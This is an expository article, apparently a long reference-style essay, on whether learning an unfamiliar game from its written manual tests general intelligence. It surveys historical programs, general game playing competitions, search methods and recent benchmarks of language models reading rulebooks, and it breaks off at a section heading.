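# Learning a New Game from Its Manual as a Test of General Intelligence

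## The claim and the background it needs

Learning a game from its manual means reading about an unfamiliar game and then playing it, with no practice in between. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers see this ability as a sign of general intelligence, and skill built through long practice at one game as a sign of something narrower. General intelligence is the broad ability that lets one person cook, argue and do mathematics. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes artificial general intelligence as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but notes that the term is even less well defined than AI.

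Reverse tic-tac-toe is a small example of the contrast. Two players take turns marking the empty cells of a three-by-three grid, as in the ordinary game, but whoever first makes three in a row loses. If the grid fills up without a line, the game is a draw. Someone who has just read these rules can play sensibly at once, keeping her own marks apart and leaving the dangerous cells to her opponent. A program that has learned ordinary tic-tac-toe over thousands of games has been trained to choose moves that give it two cells of a line with the third open, which is a bad position under the new rule. Unless it has some way to take in the new rule and change how it chooses moves, it will keep trying to make three in a row, which now loses the game.

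Reversing every habit from the ordinary game would not be quite right either. The centre is a strong opening in the ordinary game because four of the eight lines run through it. In the reverse game, despite those lines, the first player can be sure of not losing by taking the centre and then answering each of the opponent's moves in the cell directly opposite. Opposite cells then always hold different marks, so the first player never completes a line through the centre. The first player could complete a line along an edge only after the opponent had completed the line on the opposite edge, and so had already lost. A newcomer may well miss this strategy but can play a decent game without it.

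Language-based AI systems show a milder version of the program's trouble. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed finished tic-tac-toe boards to 14 models that take in pictures as well as text, gave them the rule, and asked who had won or who had lost. On average the models were right 65.7% of the time when three in a row wins and 55.5% when it loses, where guessing would give 50%. When Alam replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with made-up tags, the averages were 64.8% and 63.9%. So the models could apply the reversed rule about as well as the normal one without the familiar words. Further training two small models on one rule improved their answers under that rule but worsened them under the opposite rule. Judging finished boards is easier than choosing moves, and stronger models now exist. GPT-5.2, the best of the 14 at this game, still scored lower under the reversed rule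 (86.0%) than under the normal one (93.7%).

### Three strengths of the claim

People who agree that learning from a manual matters can mean quite different things by it.

- The *identity claim*: learning unfamiliar games from manuals is what general intelligence consists in. Whoever can do it has general intelligence, and whoever cannot lacks it.
- The *sufficiency claim*: doing it across a wide range of games is enough evidence of general intelligence. Someone who cannot do it may be generally intelligent all the same.
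- The *component claim*: it is one of the abilities that make up general intelligence. Failure counts against a system, while success alone settles little.

Published defences of the identity claim are hard to find because it has a clear counterexample. People who cannot read learn games by watching and asking, and nobody would say they lack general intelligence because they cannot read a manual.

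The sufficiency claim has defenders, though they hedge. In *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education*, Thielscher surveyed programs that receive the rules of arbitrary games and must play without human help, and wrote that such a program requires "a form of general intelligence". If so, a program that can play from the rules must have that intelligence. The qualifier "a form of" is important, because programs in general game playing competitions, which supply the rules in formal logic, did little besides play games, yet IEEE Spectrum reported that by 2015 they had gone ten years without losing to people. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, would measure a machine by how well it learns to play all conceivable human games, compared with people who have had the same time and experience. They argue that a system that excelled across that range would have the abilities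 people need to get by in the human world. Their sufficiency claim is about learning games in general, and reading is only a part of that.

Most of the support is for the component claim, but its supporters differ over how much the component matters. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it". Vinay K. Chaudhri, in Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, argued that artificial general intelligence requires machines that can interpret, adapt to and strictly follow the rules people set for them. His argument makes the ability necessary but doesn't show that it is sufficient. *An Introduction to General Game Learning*, which sketches a program that learns games from a video feed, lists reading the rulebook as only one of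 the ways people learn a game, along with experience with other games, mistakes and conversation. A learner could presumably manage without one of these by using the others.

Julian Togelius and colleagues propose a related test that doesn't use a manual. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they would give a system a video game it has never seen and let it learn by playing for about as long as a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They also have a low opinion of single-game mastery, because small changes to a game's rules or graphics can undo it.

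### From the advice taker to the Gardner test

McCarthy was unhappy with the learning programs of the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weight it gave to features of a position and stored positions from which it had lost. It improved, but in ways Samuel had anticipated. McCarthy knew of no way for a program to discover anything as abstract as "the opposition", a checkers principle about which side can force the other to give way. A person can learn the principle from a short explanation, and McCarthy saw no way to express such abstractions except in language.

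To remedy this, he proposed a program called the advice taker. It would hold a list of sentences in a formal language, probably the predicate calculus (a standard notation of logic), and draw immediate conclusions from them. If a conclusion was a command, the program would carry it out. Users could improve its behaviour by making statements to it, while knowing very little about how it worked. *Programs with Common Sense* also contrasts the sequences of commands that programmers gave machines with the way people instruct each other, which is mostly by describing a situation and adding a few commands about what they want. Descriptions let the listener use what it already knows, and their order matters less. Most rulebooks also instruct by description, explaining the pieces and the moves and then setting a goal. McCarthy planned to add learning from experience later, perhaps by telling the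 program how to do it.

McCarthy's sentences had to be in logic, and he was not writing about game manuals. The restriction to logic still held half a century later, when Thielscher expected that people would want to use ordinary language to enter the rules of games they had invented. He thought a controlled form of English might work, with a dialogue to clear up ambiguities.

Chaudhri's proposal assumes that AI systems can now read ordinary English. Chaudhri formerly led AI research at SRI International, according to his Scientific American author page. He named his test after Martin Gardner, who had written about reverse tic-tac-toe in the same magazine almost 70 years earlier. In the Gardner test, the examiner gives the AI the rules of a game in plain English only when play begins, and the AI must then follow them without human help. Connect Four, Hex and Pentago would be among the first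 games, along with many from Gardner's columns. The AI fails if it breaks a single rule. Chaudhri also wants it to play well, and says a system that passes should "master any strategy game on the fly".

Two features of this design make it harder to measure general intelligence. Late disclosure stops engineers from preparing a system for a particular game, but descriptions of Connect Four and Hex are common on the web, so an AI system trained on web text has probably encountered many of them. The ban on any breach of the rules is also stricter than anything people ask of each other. Many intelligent adults make an illegal move in their first game of chess. Chaudhri wants this strictness because he is thinking of machines that apply military rules of engagement or handle programmable money. Those uses call for reliability, which a machine can have without being generally intelligent.

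### Rules, advice, competence and mastery

A manual is any text about a game that the player receives before play, whether it contains rules, strategy advice or both. A rulebook is a manual, or the part of one, that covers only what is allowed and who wins. Strategy advice covers how to play well within those rules. In reverse tic-tac-toe, the rulebook includes the rules that players take turns and that completing a line loses, while "take the centre, then answer opposite" is strategy advice. A player who avoids defeat after reading that advice has shown that it can follow advice. Working out the same strategy from the rulebook alone is much harder, so any test has to make clear which kind of text the player had.

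The claim about manuals concerns competence, which means legal, purposeful play at about the level of an ordinary person who has just learned the game. Mastery means play at the level of strong, experienced players or above. Play can be legal without being purposeful, as *LUDOBENCH* (2026) found with the dice game Ludo. Two older models, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude-3.5-Haiku, followed the rules almost perfectly, but each agreed with the benchmark's reference player in fewer than half of its decisions. One kept bringing out new pieces, while the other concentrated on getting its pieces home.

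The game also has to be novel, meaning that the player has not met it before, in play or in training data. This is fairly easy to arrange for people. It is harder for AI systems because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's content or something close to it. Disguising an old game does not reliably solve the problem. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a version of tic-tac-toe played with nine numbers instead of a grid. The numbers fit into a magic square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so three numbers that add up to 15 are equivalent to a line in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Models played such disguised versions about as well as the original, and their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game from the rules alone. Recognising a disguised game takes skill,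 but a player that does so is no longer learning a new game.

### Language models, in-context learning and self-play

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can read instructions and reply or act. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. To play a game, the model also needs a harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, the harness froze a video game every second and sent the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and the model's own notes. The model replied with five short lists of key presses, and the game ran for another second. In two minutes of play in each of 100 games, the best of seven models, all since superseded, reached 8.5% of the median human score. Such a score reflects both the model and the harness,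 so a different harness might change it.

In-context learning is a model's use of new information in its input without any change to its trained weights. It is the closest thing a language model has to reading a manual. When the rules of reverse tic-tac-toe appear in the input, the model can play by them, and once they are removed, the model is the same as before. The weights still hold what the model learned in training, including a tendency to treat three in a row as a win. In Alam's experiment, the rules in the input conflicted with that tendency.

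Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing many games against copies of itself. The program starts with nearly random moves. After each batch of games, training shifts its weights towards the choices that led to wins, and the improved version plays against itself in the next batch. The program needs no human games. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in this way. Such a program has the rules from the start, as code that generates the legal moves and identifies the winner. But its estimates of which positions are good come from the games it has played, and if the rules change, it needs new games to correct them.

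### From page to play

To play a game from its manual, a player needs some form of game model, which is an internal or written representation of the game's states, moves and outcomes that the player can use to predict and plan. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy (2025) had a language model write a game model as a Python program, based on rules in ordinary language and records of play. The program lists the legal moves, works out what each move does and detects the end of the game. A separate planning program then used it to search ahead. Murphy took this approach because language models asked directly for a move often chose illegal ones and played without much depth.

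*An Introduction to General Game Learning* divides game learning into five parts: picking out the objects on the screen, finding the valid actions, learning a game model, determining the goal, and planning. A rulebook supplies much of the material for the middle three. The reader still has to match the words to the objects on the board and do all the planning.

Transfer from reading to play is better play caused by having read the manual. Two differences in score separate it from what practice adds:

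reading gain = score on first play with the manual − score on first play without it

practice gain = score after a set amount of play − score on first play, with the same manual

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid, subject to rules that are normally hidden. It reports scores with and without the rules, so we can calculate a reading gain. The large model Opus-5 scored 59.9 without the rules and 97.8 with them, a gain of 37.9 points. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B went from 8.0 to 10.1, a gain of only 2.1, and apparently could not do much with the rules even when it had them. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to solving every level in as many actions as people took. Those people had not seen the rules, so a score of 97.8 does not show that Opus-5 plays as well as a person who has read them.

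The route from page to play has five steps, although real players go back and forth between them:

1. Understanding the rules well enough to make legal moves and to know who has won.
2. Working out good moves from the rules, before any practice.
3. Using strategy advice, where the manual offers it.
4. Acting on what one has read, move after move, including when an old habit points the other way.
5. Improving with practice. A human reader usually arrives here already able to play, whereas a program trained by self-play starts here.

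## From a written rulebook to legal moves

Before making a first move, a player needs to learn six things from the rulebook: the board and pieces, the starting position, the order of turns, the legal moves, the effects of each move, and the conditions that end the game and decide who has won. Explaining them takes three or four sentences for reverse tic-tac-toe and a 44-page booklet for Pax Renaissance, a strategy game for hobbyists. A reader who misses one of the six may make illegal moves, or play legally but towards the wrong goal.

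### UNDERSTAND and the Monster Problem

In 1974 the psychologist John R. Hayes and Herbert A. Simon, one of the founders of AI, described UNDERSTAND, a program that turned written puzzle instructions into a problem that a separate solver could work on. They also explained it in a chapter of Klahr's *Conference Proceedings from the Tenth Annual Carnegie Cognition Symposium* (1976). They held that a person understands instructions "if he can program himself to attempt the task", even if he doesn't succeed. Most people, for example, could understand a request to prove the four-colour theorem, which no mathematician had managed at the time.

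Their main example was the Monster Problem. Three monsters hold three crystal globes, and monsters and globes both come in small, medium and large. At the start the medium monster has the small globe, the small monster has the large one, and the large monster has the medium one. Each monster should end up with the globe of its own size. Only one globe may move at a time, a monster with two globes may give away only the larger, and no monster may receive a globe while holding a larger one. (Five transfers are enough.) UNDERSTAND went from the text to a workable problem in six steps:

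1. Parse each sentence and settle what its pronouns refer to.
2. Find the sets of objects, here monsters and globes, and the relations between them, such as size and holding.
3. Build a structure in memory that can represent any situation. For this puzzle it was a list of monsters, each with a size and a list of the globes it held.
4. Find the action that changes one situation into another, here a monster giving a globe away.
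5. Match the action to an operation already in memory. Giving matched a general operation called MOVE, which detaches an object from one owner and attaches it to another.
6. Describe the structure to that operation, so that MOVE could delete the globe from the giver's list and add it to the receiver's.

The result was a small game model. The only outside knowledge UNDERSTAND needed to build it was English grammar, the function words, and a few basic operations such as MOVE. It did not need the meanings of "monster" or "globe", and nonsense words would have worked just as well.

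Ignoring meaning worked because the story in a puzzle is mostly irrelevant to the task, and the people who did best with the Monster Problem ignored it too. Two people who took the story seriously never understood the task. One got distracted by the physics, because the text mentions quantum mechanics. The other read that "monster etiquette" restricted the transfers and began to treat the problem as a social one that the monsters could solve by agreeing on a standard size.

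### Filling the gaps

UNDERSTAND could check that it had built a representation and a working move, but not whether they matched what the puzzle's writer intended. Simon and Hayes saw people use several checks that the program lacked. Some asked the experimenter whether a monster could hold more than one globe, or whether it could pass a globe only to its nearest neighbour. One reader, who had concluded that a problem had two participants, met a line that implied three and reread every sentence before continuing. People also tried another reading of a move if the first made the puzzle impossible to solve.

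Readers fill other gaps with general knowledge, sometimes wrongly. One experiment used nonsense words to disguise a puzzle about a father and two sons crossing a river, so that three creatures had to "out-wiffle" a bandersnatch. Readers often took this to mean catching or killing it. Because a hunt ends when one hunter succeeds, they thought the puzzle ended when one creature out-wiffled the bandersnatch, when in fact all three had to.

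Rulebooks for real games rely on the reader's knowledge even more. Wolfgang Lehrach, Kevin Murphy and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model a page of rules for Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with six cards. The page allows two raises in each betting round, but in the first round it treats the limit as reached after one. A poker player can reconcile the two statements by counting the forced opening bet as a raise, but a newcomer would probably have to ask.

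Readers can also correct a text that they should have left alone. Simon and a colleague, Paige, gave people an impossible algebra problem about a man who had seven times as many quarters as dimes, but whose dimes were worth $2.50 more in total than his quarters. Some people wrote down the equation exactly as stated, some objected, and others changed the problem without comment so that the quarters were worth more than the dimes. Making such changes helps when the text has a misprint, but it does harm when a rule is strange on purpose, as in reverse tic-tac-toe, where getting three in a row loses.

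### Rules written in logic

The general game playing competitions avoided these troubles by supplying the rules in logic, in the Game Description Language. A description is a set of facts and rules in any order. Words that start with a question mark are variables, and the arrow `<=` means that the first expression holds if all the later ones do. Here is part of reverse tic-tac-toe:

```
(role x)
(role o)
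(init (cell 1 1 blank))
(init (control x))

(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (control ?player))
    (true (cell ?row ?col blank)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?col ?player))
    (does ?player (mark ?row ?col)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?col x))
    (true (cell ?row ?col x)))

(<= terminal (line x))
(<= (goal x 0) (line x))
(<= (goal x 100) (line o))
```

The first four lines name the players, leave the top-left cell blank at the start, and give x the first turn. The `legal` rule lets the player whose turn it is mark any blank cell. One `next` rule puts the player's mark in the chosen cell, and the other keeps every existing x in place. The last three lines end the game when x completes a line, and give x 0 points for its own line and 100 for a line of o's. Swapping the 0 and the 100, both here and in the matching rules for o, would turn the game back into ordinary tic-tac-toe. A full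 description also includes the other eight cells, the change of turns, the draw, the definition of a line, and a "do nothing" move for the waiting player.

The rule that keeps an x in place has no counterpart in an ordinary rulebook, because every human reader assumes that a mark stays where someone put it. The logic needs the rule because any fact about the position that the rules do not derive again after a move counts as false. Someone therefore has to find and write down all such assumptions before a program can use the description. The program can then work out the legal moves by deduction alone.

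Language models can still make mistakes when they deduce the consequences of a game's rules without a logic program. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models logical descriptions of 35 games and asked for the position that would follow a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right in 95.6% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 31.3%. Listing all the legal moves was harder. Common mistakes included inventing rules and adding superfluous facts.

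Small errors matter because each position is used to produce the next. In chess, Gemini's positions overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on average, but only 85% of them were entirely correct. If mistakes were independent, a run of ten moves would be entirely correct only about one time in five. Świechowski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of moves grew.

### Rules translated into a program

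Language models can also turn rules written in plain English into a form a computer can run. In *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models*, Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2024) had models translate English rules into the description language of Ludii, a general game system, and used a parser to keep the output grammatical. Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) report in *Boardwalk* that only 72% of these descriptions compiled. They used Python instead, because language models see far more of it in training.

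Becker and colleagues asked three models to program 12 board games from written rules. To make recall harder, they renamed the games and pieces, so that tic-tac-toe became "Peridot". Each model wrote three versions of each game, and the researchers played all 108 programs by hand. Of these, 42 had no errors and 26 were unplayable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 20 error-free programs out of 36. Mistakes about which moves were legal appeared in 34 programs, about the ending or winner in 29, about effects such as captures in 21, about the board or starting position in 15, and about the order of turns in 11. Every version of Nine Men's Morris had errors, although it is a well-known game.

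People found the errors in this test, whereas Murphy and colleagues automated the checking of their *code world models*, the Python programs that a language model writes from a game's rules and records of play. Their system first records five games of random moves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the program. The system then uses each recorded move to test whether the program lists that move as legal in that position and produces the position and reward that followed. When a test fails, the system sends the error message back to the model, which writes a new version, for up to 500 calls. A search routine uses the finished program to choose moves. For games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that fills in a possible history consistent with what the player has seen. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) applies much the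 same design to smaller language models.

The researchers invented four of the ten games for the study: a larger tic-tac-toe, a chess variant on a five-by-five board, Quadranto and Hand of War. The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and had the same rules and sample games in its input. For the seven games with a simple winner, the table shows how the player with the program did over 200 matches per game, moving first in half of them.

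| Game | Invented for the study | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | no | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | no | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | yes | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Chess variant | yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | yes | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War | yes | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one in time, and neither player could see a list of legal moves. The results in backgammon and the chess variant therefore mainly reflect whether players moved legally. Gemini 2.5 Pro could turn the rules into a correct program but could not keep to them when it chose moves directly. In Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe, it moved legally but still lost, so those results reflect the search used by the player with the program.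 That player also did well at Bargaining and Leduc poker, though the poker results varied widely.

The method failed on gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring. After 500 calls, the program passed only about four-fifths of its tests. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro because Gemini forfeited nearly every match. Against a player that used the same search on the game's real code, the program caused its own side to forfeit 94% of matches.

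In the same comparison at Connect Four, the player using the written program won 97 of 200 matches against the player using the real code and lost 103, about what we would expect if the program was correct. At backgammon it lost 185 of 200, even though the program predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly. The paper describes the two players as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, but its detailed results do not support that for backgammon.

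Some of what the programs needed was not in the rulebooks. The rules for the chess variant give each piece's moves and the goal of capturing the general, but not the starting position or who moves first, so the tests and recorded games had to supply those. The "rules" for Bargaining are an essay on haggling, with advice such as being patient and knowing when to walk away, and don't explain how the game works at all. The program still predicted 98% of test moves correctly, so the model must have relied on the recorded games or on its training data, since code for Bargaining is on the internet. These experiments therefore show what a model can do with a rulebook and five sample games, which is easier than working from the rulebook alone.

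Sample games are also a poor way to find a rare rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a tie-break on material to the same chess variant. The tie-break decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between players that searched ahead. A program without the tie-break passed every test and matched the real game on more than 98% of the positions reached in the search. Yet the player using it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

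The expected harm from a gap like this is easy to calculate:

expected harm = cost of the missing rule in play × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games behind the tests. With r at 2.5%, five random games have an 88% chance of never triggering the rule, and a hundred have an 8% chance. But more examples did not solve the problem. In all of Aguilar Martín's conditions, the models correctly translated the rules in the text but failed to work out the missing one, even from moves that showed it. Adding the missing rule to the text worked better.

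### LudoBench: reading rulebooks for modern board games

The rules in these experiments were short, and the model received the positions as text. Someone who opens a new board game at home has a long illustrated rulebook and a table full of pieces. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces LudoBench, a benchmark that tests models in that situation. (It is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark for the dice game Ludo.) LudoBench has 638 questions about five games: Kingdomino, Carcassonne, Catan, Res Arcana and Pax Renaissance. Their rulebooks are 4 to 44 pages long and contain about 35 to 247 separate rules. Each question comes with one or more pictures of a game in progress and has a single correct answer.

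The questions fall into three tiers. Tier 1 questions require only a careful look at the picture, Tier 2 questions also require knowing the rules, and Tier 3 questions ask for the best result over a short stretch of play.

| Tier | Example from Kingdomino | Questions | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many crowns are in the picture? | 200 | 63% | 96.7% |
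| 2 | How many points does this kingdom score? | 200 | 36% | 89.1% |
| 3 | Which new tile adds the most points? | 238 | 8% | 82.2% |

The strongest model reached about 76% on Tier 1, and none averaged as much as 13% on Tier 3. Peper and colleagues also pooled the answers of all nine models under all the rulebook conditions. The pool contained a right answer for more than 90% of the Tier 1 questions, but for only half of the Tier 3 questions. The hobbyists were three students with some gaming experience who had been trained for the task and could consult the rulebook. Their scores are a fair target for a careful reader, though perhaps a little high for a complete beginner.

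The researchers sorted typical failures using Kingdomino, where players build a kingdom from tiles and each territory scores its number of squares times its number of crowns. Some errors came from seeing or naming things wrongly. One model called the terrains "fields" and "water" instead of using the rulebook's names, so it failed to distinguish wheat fields from grassland. Another answer gave the blue player a choice of two tiles, but the rules allow only the tile under that player's token. Models also miscounted empty cells and missed possible placements.

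Other errors came from misapplying the rules or planning poorly. Asked for a kingdom's score, one model read the board correctly but counted only the grassland squares next to the crowns. It got 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11 points, but counting the whole grassland territory gives 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17. In questions about two placements in a row, models forgot the tile they had just placed, or chose the first move that scored the most points and blocked a better second move.

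To separate what models read from what they already knew, Peper and colleagues asked each question with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text alone, and with images of its full pages, including diagrams. All the models did better with the text than with no rulebook, by almost 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. These gains are averages that include Tier 1 questions, which don't require a rulebook, so they understate how much the text helps with questions about rules.

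The models often did worse with the illustrated pages than with plain text, although people usually find illustrations helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the illustrated pages than with no rulebook. One cause was that models copied the answer from a rulebook example that looked similar to the position on the table. But the GPT and Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro did better with either form of the rulebook than with none, and the best result on any game's Tier 2 questions, 75% by o3 on Kingdomino, came with the illustrated rulebook.

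The researchers checked GPT-4o's answers to 30 rules questions about Pax Renaissance, noting whether the model had found the relevant rule and whether each answer was right. The results show where the pictures did and didn't help.

| Rulebook | Found the rule | Right answer after finding it | Right answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 30 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 16 of 30 |
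| Illustrated pages | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-4o found more of the rules with the illustrated pages than with the text, but answered one fewer question correctly. Thirty questions are too few to tell which form works better, but the results do show that finding a rule was no longer the main obstacle for this model. In one case, it correctly explained that blue pawns on the borders stand for blue concessions, then counted four on a map that had two.

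That mistake came more from misreading the picture than from misunderstanding the rules, but LudoBench cannot fully separate the two because every question depends on a picture. A model that misses more than a third of the Tier 1 questions will get many rules questions wrong even if it has understood every rule. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group, preferred a text-based game for its own benchmark, which tests learning an obscure tabletop game called Earthborne Rangers. The game's obscurity also helps, since Catan and Carcassonne are famous and models had surely seen their rules in training.

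The LudoBench scores are also about a year old. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the newest of the nine models, date from November 2025, and their makers have since replaced both. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest of the nine and the only one to pass 20% on any game's Tier 3 questions. Current models would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

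## From rules to good moves without practice

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who wins, so in principle they also determine which moves are good. A player with unlimited time could follow every possible continuation to its end and pick the best. Nobody has that much time except in very small games, so a player who has just read the rules needs a quicker way to choose.

### A proof for reverse tic-tac-toe

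In reverse tic-tac-toe, where completing a line loses the game, a short argument from the rules shows how the first player, x, can avoid losing. x takes the centre and then answers each of o's moves in the opposite cell. This way x never completes a line through the centre, and could complete an edge only after o had completed the opposite edge and lost. The opposite cell is always free because the eight cells around the centre form four opposite pairs, and after each of x's replies every pair is either full or empty.

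The second player can also avoid losing with careful play, so the game is a draw between two perfect players.

Following this proof takes no practice, but finding it requires the idea of using the board's symmetry. The same idea works on any square board with an odd number of cells per side if filling a whole row, column or diagonal loses. It fails on a five-by-five board where three in a row loses, although the rules sound nearly the same. There, o can take the cell just left of the centre, and x answers just right of it. If o then takes the far left cell of that row and x answers on the far right, x has three in a row and loses. A player therefore needs to check the proof again before using the strategy in a new game.

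### Looking ahead

A player who doesn't think of symmetry can look ahead instead. Here x is to move in reverse tic-tac-toe, and dots mark the empty cells:

```
x x .
. o x
o o .
```

Taking the top right cell completes a row of x's and loses at once. If x takes the bottom right, o can take the middle left, which forces x to fill the top right and lose. Taking the middle left wins for x, because o must then complete a line of o's in either the top right or the bottom right.

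The standard procedure for this kind of reasoning is *minimax*. The program builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until the games end. It scores each finished game from x's side, say 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Then it works backwards, taking the highest score wherever x moves and the lowest wherever o does. In this position the top right and bottom right cells are worth 0 to x and the middle left is worth 1.

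There are at most 19,683 ways to fill nine cells with x, o or nothing, so a computer can search all of reverse tic-tac-toe in a moment. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, and a program for a game that large has to stop its search early and estimate how good the unfinished positions are. Chess programmers can base these estimates on centuries of human experience with the game, but a program that has just received the rules of a new game has no such knowledge.

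*Monte Carlo tree search* gets its estimates from simulated games. It needs a game model but no advice about strategy. It repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

1. Selection: start at the current position and go down the part of the tree built so far, choosing the move with the highest selection score at each position.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
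3. Simulation: play on from there to the end of the game, in the simplest version with random moves.
4. Backup: use the result to update the averages and counts for every move on the path.

The best-known selection score is

score = Q + C × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average result so far for the player choosing the move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The program tries every move once before it uses the formula. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has an average of 0.60 after 80 tries, and another has 0.50 after 20. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the search tries the second move next, in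 case its lower average is due to bad luck. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move that it has tried most often.

At first, random games are a poor guide to good play. In the position above, the bottom right cell would average about 0.5, since a random o blunders half the time. But the selection step also chooses o's moves, for o's benefit. As the search finds that the middle left reply is good for o, it picks that reply more often, and x's average for the bottom right cell falls towards the correct value of 0.

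### The general game playing competitions

From 2005, Stanford's Logic Group organised an annual International General Game Playing Competition, where researchers tested such methods. About 10 to 15 programs entered each year. At the start of a match, each program received its role, the rules in the Game Description Language and two time limits. IEEE Spectrum gives the usual limits as 5 or 10 minutes to analyse the game and then one minute per move. The programmers could not help once the match began.

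The organisers chose a wide range of games, many of them variants of known ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The 2007 preliminaries alone took eight days and covered more than 40 games, according to CADIA, the laboratory at Reykjavik University that built the winning program.

Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe how the winning methods changed. The first programs judged positions by rules of thumb that apply to many games: it is good to have many legal moves, to leave the opponent few, and to be close to a winning position. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, also played the game against itself in the minutes before the match to work out how much weight to give each rule. This failed badly in the 2006 final, which was a form of checkers in which players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer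 had given heavy weight to restricting the opponent's choices, and the best way it found to do so was to give its own pieces away, mostly without being able to capture anything in return.

Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson's CadiaPlayer won the general game playing competition in 2007 using Monte Carlo tree search, and it won again in 2008 and 2012. By 2013 almost every general game playing program used some version of the method. A person won the first exhibition match against a program in 2005, but CadiaPlayer beat its human opponent, Chris Welty, in 2012. Later winning programs spent more of the opening minutes processing the rules so that they could search faster during play.

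A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search simulates many games in its own model of the game before making its first move. This is closer to thinking ahead than to practice, because the program learns nothing from them that the rules did not already imply.

### Fast search and understanding

A natural objection is that such programs only search the games fast, without understanding them. The programmer wrote one recipe, and the program follows it in every game. Monte Carlo tree search would soon find sound moves in reverse tic-tac-toe, but it would never discover why answering each move on the opposite square is safe. On a seven-by-seven board, it would have to start again from nothing. Genesereth raised a similar worry about specialised programs when he asked in IEEE Spectrum whether the intelligence is in the program or in the programmer who invented the recipe.

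The competitions offer some support for the objection. Genesereth and Björnsson describe a game called hodgepodge that combines several ordinary games. A person would see that the parts are independent and think about each separately. A program that doesn't detect this must consider every combination of moves, so two games with 10 possible moves each give it 100 options per turn. Researchers had published methods for finding such structure in the rules, but as of 2013 nobody had used them effectively in competition.

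Genesereth and Björnsson answer that the programmers could not have worked out the game in advance, because the program doesn't receive the rules until the match begins. The expertise in that particular game must therefore come from the program. A search program also responds to rule changes immediately, without retraining. If someone swaps the scores for winning and losing, its next move reflects the change. If understanding a rule means letting it guide one's choices in new situations, these programs have some understanding.

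That is a good defence of the programs' competence, but it doesn't support the sufficiency claim. The programs went from rules to strong play in a wide range of games and could do almost nothing else. Learning to play well from the rules apparently requires little general intelligence when the rules are written in formal logic and a computer has time to simulate thousands of games. The sufficiency claim is more plausible for players who have to read ordinary language or who can't search as fast.

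Search alone can also improve play only so far. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the general parts of Monte Carlo tree search, such as the selection rule, and kept the versions that won most across 50 games. They then tested these versions on 19 games they had set aside, with a twentieth of a second per move. The new versions outranked PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule, in about 62% of those games. Every program in this comparison evaluated positions with the same formula, which a language model had written from the rules of the game.

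However, the new programs did poorly against engines built for a single game, even at the engines' entry-level settings. They scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues concluded that search improves on a program's existing knowledge of how to evaluate positions but cannot make up for missing knowledge. Chess engines get that knowledge from long development and training, so these results fit the idea that rules and search can be enough for competent play but not for mastery.

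### How people play a game for the first time

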